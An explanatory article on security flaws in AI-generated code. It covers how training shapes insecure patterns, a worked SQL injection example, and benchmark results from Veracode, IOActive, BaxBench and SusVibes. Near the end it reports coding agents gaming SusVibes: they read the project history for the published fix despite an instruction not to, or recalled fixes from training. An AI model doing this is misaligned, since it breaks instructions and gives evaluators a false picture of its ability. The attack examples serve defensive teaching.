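# Reproduced vulnerabilities and insecure patterns in AI-generated code

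## What does it mean for a code model to reproduce a vulnerability?

A code model is a language model (a program that predicts text) trained on large amounts of source code so that it can write software. Some programmers use one to complete the line they are typing. Others give a whole task to a coding agent, a model that edits files, runs commands and installs software until the job is done. Either way, the code may do what the programmer wanted and still contain a flaw that security specialists described twenty years ago.

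A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker can use to make the program do something its owner did not intend. A code model reproduces a vulnerability when it writes code with the same flaw as earlier, publicly known code, whether or not it copies the text.

### How training on public code shapes the output

The *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Qwen Team at the Chinese company Alibaba made one such model. The team continued training a general language model on trillions of tokens, which are words, parts of words and punctuation marks. Most of these came from material that people had written, namely source code in 370 programming languages from GitHub, a public site for storing and sharing code, and web pages on programming and other subjects. Whole projects, rather than single files, supplied about 600 billion tokens. The collection ran up to 30 September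 2025.

During this stage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next in a text, and training adjusts the model to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. For a text with tokens x₁ to xₙ, training lowers the sum of −log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over all positions t, which has no term for whether the code is safe.

Suppose seven in ten of the training functions that look up a customer paste the customer's name directly into a database command, and nothing earlier in the files distinguishes them from the other three. A model that fits this data well will give the pasted version a probability of about 0.7. If the tool always outputs the most probable continuation, it will write the pasted version every time, although only 70% of the training functions did.

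*Asleep at the Keyboard?* (2021), by Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues, describes how an early version of GitHub's assistant Copilot returned the most likely completion of the code so far, which was not necessarily the best or the most secure. Prompt details irrelevant to the task could also change the quality of the result. Copilot ran on OpenAI's Codex model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), which introduced Codex, adds that when the user's code contains subtle mistakes, the model may continue it with code that looks good but is wrong, even when it is capable of writing better code.

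Developers now train models further after the initial training on prediction. The Qwen Team fine-tuned its model on example answers, some of them filtered for security as well as correctness, and built about 800,000 programming tasks whose solutions can be checked automatically by running tests. Public code is therefore the starting point for a current model's behaviour but doesn't fully explain it. However, test suites measure whether code works, so a secure solution and an insecure one earn the same reward unless a test imitates an attack.

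### Weaknesses, vulnerabilities and packages

Most of the vocabulary comes from two public catalogues. One is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a numbered list of types of software and hardware weakness maintained by the American organisation MITRE. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* defines a weakness as a condition that could, under certain circumstances, contribute to a vulnerability. The current version, 5.0, came out on 28 October 2026 and contains 956 weaknesses, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026).

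The other catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), records specific vulnerabilities in specific products. *Vulnerabilities* (2022), from the US standards agency NIST, explains that a CVE identifier ties a flaw to particular versions of the software, so people discussing it can be sure they mean the same one. Many CVE entries can fall under one CWE class. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89, and CVE can have a separate entry for each product in which someone has found and reported it.

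An insecure pattern is a common way of writing code that works but belongs to one of these known classes of weakness. Research papers often call such code "vulnerable", which is a looser use of the word than the definition above. Pearce and colleagues, for instance, counted a program as vulnerable if it definitely contained code with the characteristics of a CWE class, without considering whether an attacker could exploit it.

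Researchers usually find such patterns with a static analyser, a program that checks code for weaknesses without running it. GitHub's analyser, CodeQL, has a rule for SQL injection in Python, described in *SQL query built from user-controlled sources*, which traces values from where a user supplies them to where the program sends a query. Other weaknesses depend on circumstances outside the file. For those, Pearce and colleagues mention methods such as fuzzing, which means running a program on many unusual inputs, and in their own study they read some of the programs by hand.

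Most programs also rely on code that other people wrote. A software package that a program needs to run is called a dependency. Programmers install packages by name from a public store called a package registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. One command fetches a package, often along with other packages it needs, and the program takes on any flaws they contain.

### A query that works and is unsafe

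SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Imagine a website on which signed-in users can search through their own items. The following Python function, modelled on an example in MITRE's *CWE-89*, builds the query by joining strings:

```python
def find_items(conn, owner, name):
    query = ("SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = '" + owner
             + "' AND name = '" + name + "'")
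    return conn.execute(query).fetchall()
```

When the user ana searches for `lamp`, the condition in the query reads `owner = 'ana' AND name = 'lamp'`, and the database returns her lamp. Now she types `lamp' OR 'a'='a` into the search box. The quotation mark after "lamp" closes the piece of text early, and the rest of her input becomes part of the command:

```sql
SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = 'ana' AND name = 'lamp' OR 'a'='a'
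```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so the condition holds for every row in the table and ana sees every user's items. MITRE notes that on databases that accept several commands in one string, a similar input can also delete the items.

The remedy is to send the command and the values separately:

```python
def find_items(conn, owner, name):
    query = "SELECT * FROM items WHERE owner = ? AND name = ?"
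    return conn.execute(query, (owner, name)).fetchall()
```

The question marks are parameters. The database reads the command with two gaps in it and treats whatever fills them as data. It searches for an item named `lamp' OR 'a'='a` when given the hostile input, and finds none.

A programmer who wants to know whether the function works might store one lamp for ana and write this test:

```python
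assert find_items(conn, "ana", "lamp") == [("ana", "lamp")]
```

Both versions pass, and would also pass with "chair" or "table". The first version would fail on a name with an apostrophe, such as O'Reilly, or on a test that contains the attack, but someone has to think of writing that test. *SoK* (Wu, Li et al., 2025), a survey of 149 papers on the security of AI for code, found the same gap in the benchmarks researchers use to compare models. Most of them score code by running it against tests, which code with an insecure pattern can pass.

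The database system MySQL introduced prepared statements, which keep commands separate from user input, in 2004. Twenty years later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI were still urging manufacturers to adopt them, in an alert noting that SQL injection persists in commercial products (CISA and the FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Use SQL Injection Vulnerabilities to Compromise Systems* (2024)). Public code from those two decades contains both prepared statements and string-built queries. Even warnings add insecure examples, as in a revision of the Python documentation, Python's *gh-95271*, which shows a string-built query under a comment warning against ever writing one.

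The safe and unsafe forms can also look very similar. In GitHub's example for CodeQL, the safe line has a comma where the unsafe one has a percent sign, and it leaves out two quotation marks. A third line, which has the comma but keeps the quotation marks, is also marked as bad. In an example from Pearce and colleagues, Copilot completed the login code of a web application, and CodeQL reported CWE-89 (SQL injection) in the result.

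### Four failures

The search function contains an insecure pattern. An analyst can recognise such a pattern from the code and a description of the weakness, without referring to any particular earlier program.

In a narrower sense, a model reproduces a vulnerability when it repeats a specific known flaw that a programmer once wrote in a real project and that someone later found and fixed, perhaps under a CVE number. Showing this requires a record of the old code and its fix. *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?* (2022) gave Copilot 153 settings in which programmers had earlier written vulnerable code, and checked whether it produced the old flaw, the later fix or something else. The old CVE number does not apply to the new code, because it belongs to one product, and the same mistake elsewhere would need its own entry.

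The literature also uses "reproduce" to mean copying a flaw from the prompt. Wu and colleagues gave models prompts containing either a vulnerable function or, as a control, its repaired version, and compared how often the flaw appeared in the models' output. This comparison does not show whether a flaw came from the training data.

A model can also write code that has no flaws of its own but depends on an outdated API or library. A deprecated API is a library function that its maintainers have told users to stop using, sometimes for security reasons. A library version with a published CVE is a more direct problem, because installing it brings the flaw into the program. The Qwen Team's collection ended in September 2025, so it could not include a warning from that October, and code written before an older warning can stay in training data indefinitely. A static analyser that reads only the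 new file may find nothing to report, so someone has to compare the library versions with the CVE catalogue.

Package hallucination occurs when a model writes code that names a package that does not exist in the registry at the time. Of the four failures, this is normally the easiest to notice, because the installation stops with an error. It becomes dangerous when an attacker has registered the invented name in advance, a practice called slopsquatting.

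A single answer from a model can contain more than one of these failures, and a tool that detects one may miss the others. CodeQL's SQL injection rule does not check whether a package exists, and a registry lookup will confirm that a package exists without detecting that its version is ten years old.

### Three possible causes

When a model produces a familiar flaw, the simplest explanation is verbatim memorisation, meaning that the model has retained a passage of its training text and outputs it again. *Towards Privacy-Preserving Code Generation* (2025) reports that code models memorised licences, documentation, data structures and even unique snippets, and that they memorised frequent material more readily than rare material. Most of what the researchers recovered was close to the original but not identical.

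A model can reproduce a vulnerability without having memorized a particular passage of code. If much public code handles a situation in one way, a model can do the same in a program unlike any it has met. *Broken by Default* (2026) proposes this explanation for a flaw in C programs written by models. To reserve memory for a list, a program multiplies the number of items by the size of each. If the number is large enough, the product exceeds what the computer can represent and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory. Most public C code doesn't check for this, and *Broken by Default* suggests that models may have learned the unchecked version as the correct one. This is a hypothesis about the training data, inferred from the code the models wrote.

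Generated code may be vulnerable because it omits a check that nobody requested. For example, a programmer might ask for a function that finds items without mentioning that untrusted users will type into the search box. The model may be able to write a parameterized query, but nothing in the request makes that the more likely output.

Habit and omission are hard to keep apart, because a missing check leaves no text behind. A model that has trained on thousands of files without the check has, in a sense, learned to leave it out. The explanations do predict different results when researchers intervene:

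| Intervention | If the cause is memorisation | If it is a learned habit | If it is an unrequested check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training data for the output | One long match or near-copy | Many loose resemblances in unrelated projects | Nothing distinctive |
| Train again without the matching files | The flaw disappears | The flaw stays until the pattern itself becomes rare | The flaw stays |
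| Request the missing protection | Unclear | The flaw tends to persist | The flaw disappears |

Each of these tests has difficulties. A search requires access to the training data, and an exact search would miss the near-copies that make up most memorised code. A search can also overstate copying, because a one-line query is so short and common that a match proves very little. Retraining a model is expensive, but comparing two models that differ only in how much insecure code they trained on would give the cleanest evidence of habit.

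Adding a request for security to the prompt is an easy test, but it is informative mainly when the flaw survives. If the flaw disappears, the model may have lacked only the request, or it may have had a weak habit that the instruction overrode. If the flaw remains, a missing request cannot fully explain it. The model might be unable to recognise the problem, which researchers can check by having it review its own code. *Broken by Default* ran both tests and found that security instructions changed little, even though the models often identified the flaws on review. This is evidence against both ignorance and a missing request as explanations.

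## How often do models write insecure code, and are newer models better?

In 2021, Pearce and colleagues gave Copilot 89 unfinished programs and collected its suggestions for completing them. They had designed each program so that the missing part could introduce a particular weakness, usually one from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous. About 40% of the 1,689 resulting programs contained the weakness.

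That figure applies to tasks where a security mistake is easy to make. Sorting a list, for example, carries no risk of SQL injection, so the share of insecure programs among everything Copilot wrote was probably lower. Later studies also use risky tasks, so their rates apply only to tasks of that kind. They didn't give the tasks to human programmers, so we can't tell from the rates whether people would have done better.

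### Veracode's 80 tasks

Copilot has since moved on to newer models. The longest series of measurements on newer models comes from Veracode, an American company that sells tools for finding and fixing security flaws. Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026) describes a test of 80 tasks, with five for each combination of four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python) and four security weaknesses. In each task, a model completes a function from a comment describing what the function should do. Both secure and insecure code would satisfy the comment, and the prompt does not mention security. Veracode then runs its own static analyser on the result.

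A model passes a task if the analyser does not find the weakness, and the secure pass rate is the share of tasks it passes. A model can pass even if the function does not work as intended. Veracode separately checks syntax. The share of outputs with correct syntax rose from about 50% in 2023 to more than 95% in spring 2026, but syntactically correct code can still do the wrong thing.

The four weaknesses include SQL injection, cross-site scripting (XSS, CWE-80) and the use of an insecure cryptographic algorithm (CWE-327), such as an old encryption method that modern computers can break. XSS occurs when a website inserts a visitor's text into a page without neutralising it, so any script in the text runs in the browser of everyone who opens the page.

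Log injection (CWE-117) is less well known. Many programs keep a log, a running record of events that administrators consult when something goes wrong. A login function might contain this line:

```python
log.info("Failed login for " + username)
```

An attacker can enter a username that contains a line break followed by a forged record, such as a successful login by someone else. The log then has two lines instead of one, and an investigator may believe both. The program can prevent this by removing or encoding line breaks before it writes the entry.

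### A flat year, then a rise

The first edition, published in July 2025, covered more than 100 models, and Veracode found that they introduced a vulnerability in 45% of cases, a pass rate of 55%. The average was 55% again in spring 2026 and 56% that July, when Veracode's *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026) reported that security had stalled. Press coverage repeated this, including The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026), which reported that the pass rate had not moved in a year.

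Those statements are out of date. On 29 October 2026, Veracode (2026) reported an average of 62% and called it the first meaningful gain since 2025. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6-Sol tied for first at 73%.

But the two averages cover different models. In *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, a blog post that checks the October figures, Vonk (2026) points out that Veracode tested 11 models in July and 18 in October. Part of the rise may come from the added models being stronger. The weakest of the 18 still scored between 44% and 50%.

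The record score of 73% is also a smaller improvement than it looks. Veracode's announcement compared it with a "previous high of 68%", which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored in July. But a year earlier, Veracode (2025) had given GPT-5 Mini 72% and GPT-5 70%. If each model attempts 80 equally weighted tasks once, as the earlier editions suggest, 72% and 73% must both be 58 passes (72.5%), rounded differently, because no other number of passes rounds to either figure.

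OpenAI's best score has barely changed since October 2025, while Anthropic's has risen to 73%. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 49% that month and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 50%. Anthropic's rise came after spring 2026, when Veracode tested Claude 4.5 and 4.6 models and saw no improvement. Judging by these two companies, the recent gain is partly due to Anthropic catching up with OpenAI.

Chance alone could produce many of the smaller differences. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the standard error of a pass rate p measured on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 0.7 and n = 80, this is about five percentage points, so a two-point gap between models is little evidence of a real difference. The 24-point gap between Opus 4.1 and Opus 5.5 is about three times the standard error of the difference, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

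Veracode also compared scores by models' specialisation and size. In July 2026, models specialised in code averaged 51% and general-purpose models 52%. Models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) averaged 53%, and small ones 51%. In October the gap between large and small models widened, with large ones averaging 55% and small ones 51%, according to Vonk.

Reasoning, where a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, seems to matter more. In October 2025, GPT-5 scored 18 points higher than GPT-5-chat, a version without reasoning. Veracode suggests that the intermediate steps work like an internal code review. The July 2026 edition compared reasoning and non-reasoning models in general and found an advantage of only five points (56% against 51%). The models differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

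### Which weakness improved

The average is near 60% because models avoid two of the weaknesses most of the time and fall into the other two most of the time. The table combines the spring figures with those from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026), published in July, and the October figures as Vonk gives them.

| Secure pass rate | Spring 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
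| Weak cryptography | 86% | 87% | 87.4% |
| SQL injection | 82% | 83% | 83.7% |
| Cross-site scripting | 15% | 15% | 18% |
| Log injection | 13% | 12% | 12.6% |
| Mean of the four rates | 49% | 49.3% | 50.4% |
| Overall average announced | 55% | 56% | 62% |

Cross-site scripting was the only weakness whose rate moved by more than a point between July and October. It rose three points, but each weakness accounts for a quarter of the tasks, so that adds only 0.75 points to the overall average. The other three weaknesses together add less than half a point, which leaves nearly five points of the six-point gain unexplained.

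Vonk, who noticed the discrepancy, suggests that Veracode may weight the categories differently or use different numbers of tasks. The bottom two rows of the table show the same discrepancy before October. In spring 2026, when Veracode did specify five tasks for each combination, the overall average was six points higher than the mean of the four rates.

A likelier explanation is that the breakdowns include older models. Vonk averaged the 18 scores on the October leaderboard and got 62.1%, so the headline figure covers the newly tested models. The averages for large models (55%) and small models (51%) are both well below that, which would be hard to explain if they covered the same 18 models. If the rates for each weakness also include earlier models, they understate the newest models' rates.

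Scores for individual models support this. In August 2026, Veracode ran the test on another OpenAI model. *GPT-5.6 Sol Shows Why a Better Model Isn’t a Uniformly Safer Model* reports that it scored 60% on cross-site scripting, compared with 50% for GPT-5.5. Both are far above the 18% in the table. A high overall score also requires a minimum score on the hard half of the test. To reach 73%, a model has to pass 58 of 80 tasks, so even if it passes all 40 on SQL injection and cryptography, it must pass 18 of the 40 on cross-site scripting and log injection, or 45%. The mean of the published rates for those two categories is about 15%.

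So the best current models are probably much better at avoiding cross-site scripting than the averages suggest. Models have improved less at avoiding log injection. Veracode called it a pronounced weakness of GPT-5.6 Sol, and the average has stayed close to 12% since the first edition.

According to Veracode, models have become better at preventing cross-site scripting but not log injection because they are good at recognising local patterns and bad at following data through a program. Programmers usually prevent cross-site scripting with a recognisable pattern, such as writing `textContent` instead of `innerHTML` or using a framework that neutralises text by default, and recent code contains many examples of both. Vonk argues that to prevent log injection, a model has to trace a value from the user to the log, possibly through several functions.

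This may be right, but the login example above needs no tracing, since the username obviously comes from a user. Convention could also explain the result. Programmers rarely clean a value before logging it, and some rely on a logging system that encodes line breaks automatically. An analyser that reads only the completed function can't detect such a system and may report a flaw that the finished program wouldn't have.

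Results also vary by language. In October, the average pass rate was 31% for Java and between 57% and 64% for the other three languages. Veracode has reported a steady upward trend for Java, though from a very low level. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85% in Python, up from GPT-5.5's 70%, but its overall score was only two points higher. With 20 tasks per language, it passed three more tasks in Python but only about two more overall, so it must have done slightly worse in C# or Java.

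Veracode has a commercial interest in these numbers. It ended its July announcement by recommending its own products, and Vonk reports that its October post concluded that a mid-range model with Veracode's scanner beats a top model without verification. In its favour, the company did publish a result that makes models look better. But Veracode sells the analyser it used to identify flaws, and outsiders can't reconstruct the headline figure from the published breakdowns.

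### A wider range of weaknesses

Programs can have many more weaknesses than these four. *The Security Gap in AI-Generated Code* (Flood, 2026), a study for the security consultancy IOActive, used 730 prompts in 27 languages, covering mobile apps, cloud configuration, authentication and other areas. As in Veracode's test, the prompts did not ask for secure code. The study tested 23 models directly, along with three coding applications, one of them in two configurations.

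Seventy-two automated detectors graded the answers without running them. An answer earned two points for adequate protection, one for partial protection and none if it contained a vulnerability with no meaningful defence. The security score is the share of available points earned, so partial protection counts towards it, whereas Veracode's criterion is pass or fail. About 53% of the answers earned full marks and 32% earned nothing. The 27 scores in the ranking average 59.8%, although the study elsewhere gives the average as 58.9% and 58.1%.

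Newer models were hardly better. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 57.2%, GPT-4 57.9% and GPT-5.4 59.5%. The most recent Anthropic model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 55.9%. These scores agree with the flat part of Veracode's series, but the study includes none of the models behind the October gain, so it can't confirm or contradict that gain.

The highest-scoring model without an application around it was StarCoder2, a small open model from 2024, at 62.8%. StarCoder2 is unlikely to be better than GPT-5.4 at writing secure code. Its score may be high partly because the grades do not depend on whether the code works. A short or incomplete answer gives a detector less to flag, while a more capable model that builds the whole feature has more chances to make a mistake.

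Coding applications made a larger difference. OpenAI's Codex app, running GPT-5.4, scored 78.7%, 19 points more than the same model on its own. With added security instructions, it scored 83.8%. Anthropic's Claude Code scored 63.4%, compared with 55.9% for the Opus model it used. Veracode tests only models without such tools, so its rates may be too pessimistic for programmers who work with a coding agent. But the improvement depends heavily on the product, and even with the best configuration, 90 of the 730 answers had a vulnerability that the detectors flagged as exploitable.

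The wider range of prompts also exposed failures that Veracode's test could not have found. Among the 81 answers that should have limited how many requests a user can send, 98.8% had no limit. Containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, had insecure settings in 70.2% of answers. Some of these findings depend on what counts as the program's responsibility, since many companies limit requests at a separate gateway.

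The category figures deserve less weight than the ranking because some of them conflict. The study describes memory safety as 100% secure, but its list of the worst categories includes buffer overflows, a classic memory error, at 61.1% vulnerable. It also gives two vulnerability rates for Python, 43.4% and 33.7%. Its rate for Rust is consistently about 15%, much lower than either.

Flood also repeated the same prompts to see how much the answers varied. A model usually chooses each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. With the temperature at 1.0, Flood ran a set of tests five times on each of 20 models. A model's average score typically differed by six or seven points between its best and worst runs. On 13.8% of the tests, the answer was fully secure in one run and completely unprotected in another. In one case, a model asked for code to read XML files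 (a common format for exchanging data) sometimes switched off a feature that attackers can use to reach other files, and sometimes left it on.

### Attacking the running program

A static analyser predicts from a program's code that an attack would work, but researchers can also run the program and try the attack. Vero, Mündler and colleagues (2025) did this in *BaxBench*, a benchmark in which models write the backends of web applications, the server code that handles requests. Its 392 tasks combine 28 application descriptions with 14 frameworks across six programming languages.

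Functional tests first send ordinary requests to each answer's running server and check the responses. Scripts written by security experts then attack the server, for example by sending hostile input or requesting files that should be inaccessible. An answer counts as secure only if it passes all the functional tests and none of the attacks succeeds.

The best model in the original paper, OpenAI's o1, produced working backends for only about 60% of the tasks. On average, the researchers could exploit around half of each model's working programs. These results are for models from early 2025, all several generations older than the leaders in Veracode's October edition.

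BaxBench scores and Veracode's pass rates measure different things, even when the percentages look similar. The share of tasks with a working and secure answer is a product:

P(works and resists attack) = P(works) × P(resists attack, given that it works)

Suppose 60% of a model's programs work and half of those resist the attacks, giving a combined score of 30%. If 90% of a later model's programs work and half of those resist the attacks, the score rises to 45%, even though a working program is just as likely to be vulnerable as before. Whether newer models write safer code therefore has to be judged separately, by the share of working programs that resist the attacks. A higher combined score is still good for users, who need programs that are both working and secure.

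Veracode's rate, by contrast, leaves out the first factor, so a model could improve its score by writing code that does less.

The two methods also make different mistakes. Static analysers give false alarms, which make models' code look less secure than it is. For example, a program might build an SQL query by joining strings, but first convert the user's input to a whole number. The number can't contain an SQL command, so the query is safe, but an analyser that doesn't account for the conversion will still report it.

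Analysers also miss logic errors. For example, a web shop might show a customer any invoice whose number appears in the address. The query is parameterised and the page escapes all text, so the code contains no dangerous pattern. But the program never checks whose invoice it is, so a customer can read other people's invoices by changing the number. Detecting this requires knowing what the shop is supposed to allow. A tester who knows the rules can find the flaw in seconds by logging in as one customer and requesting another's invoice.

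Exploit tests have few false alarms, because a successful attack demonstrates the flaw, but they detect only the flaws that their attacks trigger. A program might block the hostile input used in the test but accept a slightly different one, or it might fail only when two requests arrive at the same moment. The share of programs that testers exploit is therefore a minimum estimate of the share that are vulnerable. An analyser's failure rate may be too high or too low, because analysers both raise false alarms and miss flaws.

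The choice between static analysis and exploit tests depends largely on how much work each takes. An analyser can grade thousands of short functions automatically, including code that isn't part of a complete program. An exploit test needs a running application and an expert to write attacks for each scenario. This is why the broadest counts, such as IOActive's, come from static detectors, while BaxBench and SusVibes, a benchmark built from tasks in real software projects, cover fewer situations but also check that the code works.

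## Do models bring back vulnerabilities that were already found and fixed?

Veracode's test checks for types of weakness. Other researchers test whether a model brings back one particular flaw by removing the code that once contained it and having the model write that code again. The project's history contains both the flaw and its fix, so the researchers know exactly what to check.

*Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, by Owura Asare and two colleagues, was an early version of this test. The researchers took 153 cases from a public collection of flaws in C and C++ projects. For each case, they deleted the vulnerable lines and everything after them in the file, then let Copilot continue. Copilot wrote the original flaw about 33% of the time and the programmers' eventual fix about 25% of the time. The rest of its output matched neither and may still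 have been insecure.

The collection ends in 2019 and Copilot came out in 2021, so its training data could have included the flawed file, the repaired file or both. Copilot produced the fix more often for recently published vulnerabilities.

Asare and colleagues tested Copilot on cases in which human developers had introduced a vulnerability, and Copilot repeated the mistake in a third of them. They concluded that Copilot was not as bad as human developers, but the humans' failure rate was 100% only because the researchers had picked cases in which they failed.

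### Removing a feature and requesting it again

Copilot only had to continue a file. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, set coding agents a larger task, adding a whole feature to an existing project. "Vibe coding" means describing software to an agent and accepting its code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, first appeared in December 2025. They build each task as follows:

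1. They find a commit (a saved set of changes) that repaired a known vulnerability in a Python project and also changed the project's tests.
2. They go back to the version just before the repair, which still contains the vulnerable feature.
3. One agent deletes the feature. Another writes a request for it in the style of an ordinary feature request, without mentioning security.
4. A third agent compares the request with the repaired code. If the repair contains anything that the request doesn't call for, the process starts again with a larger deletion.
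5. The agent under test receives the incomplete project and the request, and writes the feature. It can read files, run its code and revise it.
6. The researchers run the project's existing functional tests, then the security tests that the human programmers added with the repair.

Before a task is accepted, the tests are run on three versions of the project. The version without the feature must fail, the old vulnerable version must pass the functional tests but fail the security tests, and the repaired version must pass both.

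The researchers started with about 20,000 records of security fixes and ended with 186 tasks from 100 projects, covering 79 CWE classes. They excluded most records because the project wasn't in Python or the fix came without tests. The projects average 236,000 lines of code. The reference solutions change 175 lines on average, while the original security fixes changed about 30.

### A login check that is too fast

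One task comes from Django, a Python web framework. Django stores a hash of each password, a scrambled form from which the password is hard to recover. The hash is deliberately slow to compute, which slows attackers who try many guesses. The function `verify_password` checks a typed password against the stored hash.

Some accounts have no usable password, for example because their owners sign in through another service. The agent under test, SWE-agent running Claude 4 Sonnet, handled them in the obvious way. In simplified form:

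```python
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    return False
```

The refusal is correct but immediate, whereas Django takes about as long to reject a nonexistent username as it would to do a real check. An attacker can therefore try a list of usernames and time the refusals. A fast refusal means the account exists, and the attacker can then send its owner a fraudulent email.

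The repaired version does some unnecessary hashing before it refuses:

```python
if password is None or not is_password_usable(encoded):
    make_password(random_text)  # takes about as long as a real check
    return False
```

Both versions return `False`, so a functional test that checks the result can't distinguish them. Judging by its name, the security test, `test_make_password_calls`, checks for the extra hashing.

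In another task, the agent had to restore the code that keeps a website's users logged in. Its version recorded when each session began and how long it should last, but never checked whether that time had passed, so a stolen login cookie would keep working after it should have expired. The model could have made either mistake without having memorised the old code, so a failed security test shows that the flaw has returned but doesn't show what caused it.

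### Working code, usually with the old flaw

Zhao and colleagues tested four models in each of three coding agents, for a total of 12 settings. The functional pass rate is the share of tasks in which the code passes the functional tests. The secure pass rate is the share of all tasks in which the code passes both the functional and the security tests. Each cell gives the functional rate first and the secure rate second.

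| Coding agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0% / 11.8% | 21.5% / 5.4% | 18.3% / 6.5% | 37.1% / 12.9% |
| OpenHands | 53.2% / 11.8% | 36.0% / 9.1% | 19.9% / 8.1% | 50.5% / 10.8% |
| Claude Code | 41.4% / 5.9% | 40.3% / 8.6% | 12.9% / 3.8% | 34.9% / 6.5% |

Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent wrote working code for 106 of the 186 tasks, the most of any system tested, but only 22 of those solutions passed the security tests and 79% failed. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest secure rate, but it beat Claude 4 Sonnet by only two tasks.

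The researchers also compared the models on tasks that all four had solved, to separate security from general ability. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the weakest at programming, had the highest share of secure solutions (30.4%), and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest (18.3%). These shared sets are small. In Claude Code, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 24 tasks, so the shared set can't be larger than that.

A security test can also reject secure code. In a task from Jinja, a Python tool for generating web pages, the test required an error message containing the words "Spaces are not allowed". An agent blocked the attack but failed the test because it worded its message differently. In *Agent Security League*, a report for the security company Endor Labs, Compagna (2026) identified 21 such tasks among the 200 in the first version of SusVibes. For the current version, five software engineers reviewed the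 security tests and rewrote many of them, which left 186 tasks. The first version's headline figures, 61% functional and 10.5% secure, are therefore out of date.

### Naming the danger in advance

The agents in these runs had already received a general reminder to follow best security practices. Zhao and colleagues then tried two stronger prompts on Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. With the first, the agent chose the most relevant weaknesses from a list of CWE classes before it wrote any code. With the second, the researchers told it which CWE class the task involved.

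| Prompt | Functional | Secure | Working solutions that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
| Agent picks likely weaknesses | 50.0% | 14.5% | 29% |
| Researchers name the weakness | 55.4% | 15.1% | 27% |

The hints raised the secure rate by about three points but lowered the rate of working code by up to seven. The larger drop came when the agent had to choose the relevant weakness itself. Telling it the right weakness lowered the rate of working code by less than two points and improved security slightly more than letting it choose. According to Compagna, the hints did not raise the secure rate at all in the first version of the paper.

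A three-point gain amounts to six tasks and could be partly chance. Compagna ran the same 20 SusVibes tasks ten times and found that the secure rate had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

The agent also chose classes poorly on its own. It named an average of seven per task, although most tasks have only one correct class, and still often missed the right one. Even when the researchers supplied the class, about 73% of the working solutions failed the security tests. An agent can know, for example, that a task involves information leaking through timing without knowing that a refused login has to be slow.

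### Newer models do better

All four models are now old. Endor Labs, which sells tools for securing code, has tested newer ones on the first version's tasks and publishes the results as the Agent Security League. Its rates cover 179 tasks because it excludes the 21 over-strict ones. When it repeated the original run of Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent, 55.0% of the solutions were functional and 7.5% were secure, somewhat below the rates first published.

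In April 2026, Compagna (2026), in *Is AI Coding Safe?*, announced the league with the conclusion that agents were getting better at writing working code but not at writing safe code. Since then the best secure rate has about doubled:

| Reported | Agent and model | Functional | Secure | Working solutions that are secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Codex, GPT-5.4 | 62.6% | 17.3% | 28% |
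| June 2026 | Cursor, GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% | 28% |
| September 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 43% |
| November 2026 | Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.2 | 64.8% | 36.9% | 57% |

Part of the early rise comes from a change in scoring. In June, Endor Labs corrected errors in how it counted failed security tests and extended its checks for cheating, and GPT-5.4's rate rose from 17.3% to 21.8% without a new run. The later rise is too large to be explained by the scoring change, and it isn't limited to Anthropic's models. Haynes (2026) reports in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored just behind Fable 5.1.

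Each score reflects the agent as well as the model. Endor Labs found that Fable 5 had a secure rate of 19.0% in Claude Code and just under 30% in Cursor.

The November figures come from Endor Labs' *Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*. Fable 5.2's functional rate is 22 points below Fable 5.1's, probably because Endor Labs removed more of its solutions. It removed 63 from Fable 5.2 because the model had recalled the original project's published fix, compared with only 17 from Fable 5.1. The functional rate fell by 40 tasks, so the 46 extra removals are enough to account for the whole drop.

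### Copied and remembered fixes

In the first version of SusVibes, each task came with the project's full history, including the repair, so an agent could find the answer without remembering it. SWE-agent running Claude Opus 4.6 looked at the history in 163 of 200 tasks, despite an instruction not to. Its secure rate fell from 64.0% to 1.5% when Compagna discounted those solutions. The same adjustment lowered the rate for Qwen3-Coder-Next, which had the highest secure rate on the benchmark's public leaderboard, from 48.0% to 1.5%.

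Both teams now hide a project's history, but they can't remove a repair from a model's training data. The repairs in SusVibes are public and up to ten years old, so a recent model has probably trained on many of them.

Endor Labs recognises a remembered fix most clearly by details that an agent could not have worked out from the project, such as long comments copied word for word, the original programmer's typing errors, or a CVE number that appears nowhere in the prompt (Compagna, 2026, *Recall, not reasoning*). In a task from the website system Plone, a model reproduced the real fix's comments about which file types a browser may display. By June 2026, such recall made up 137 of 182 confirmed cases of what Endor Labs calls cheating.

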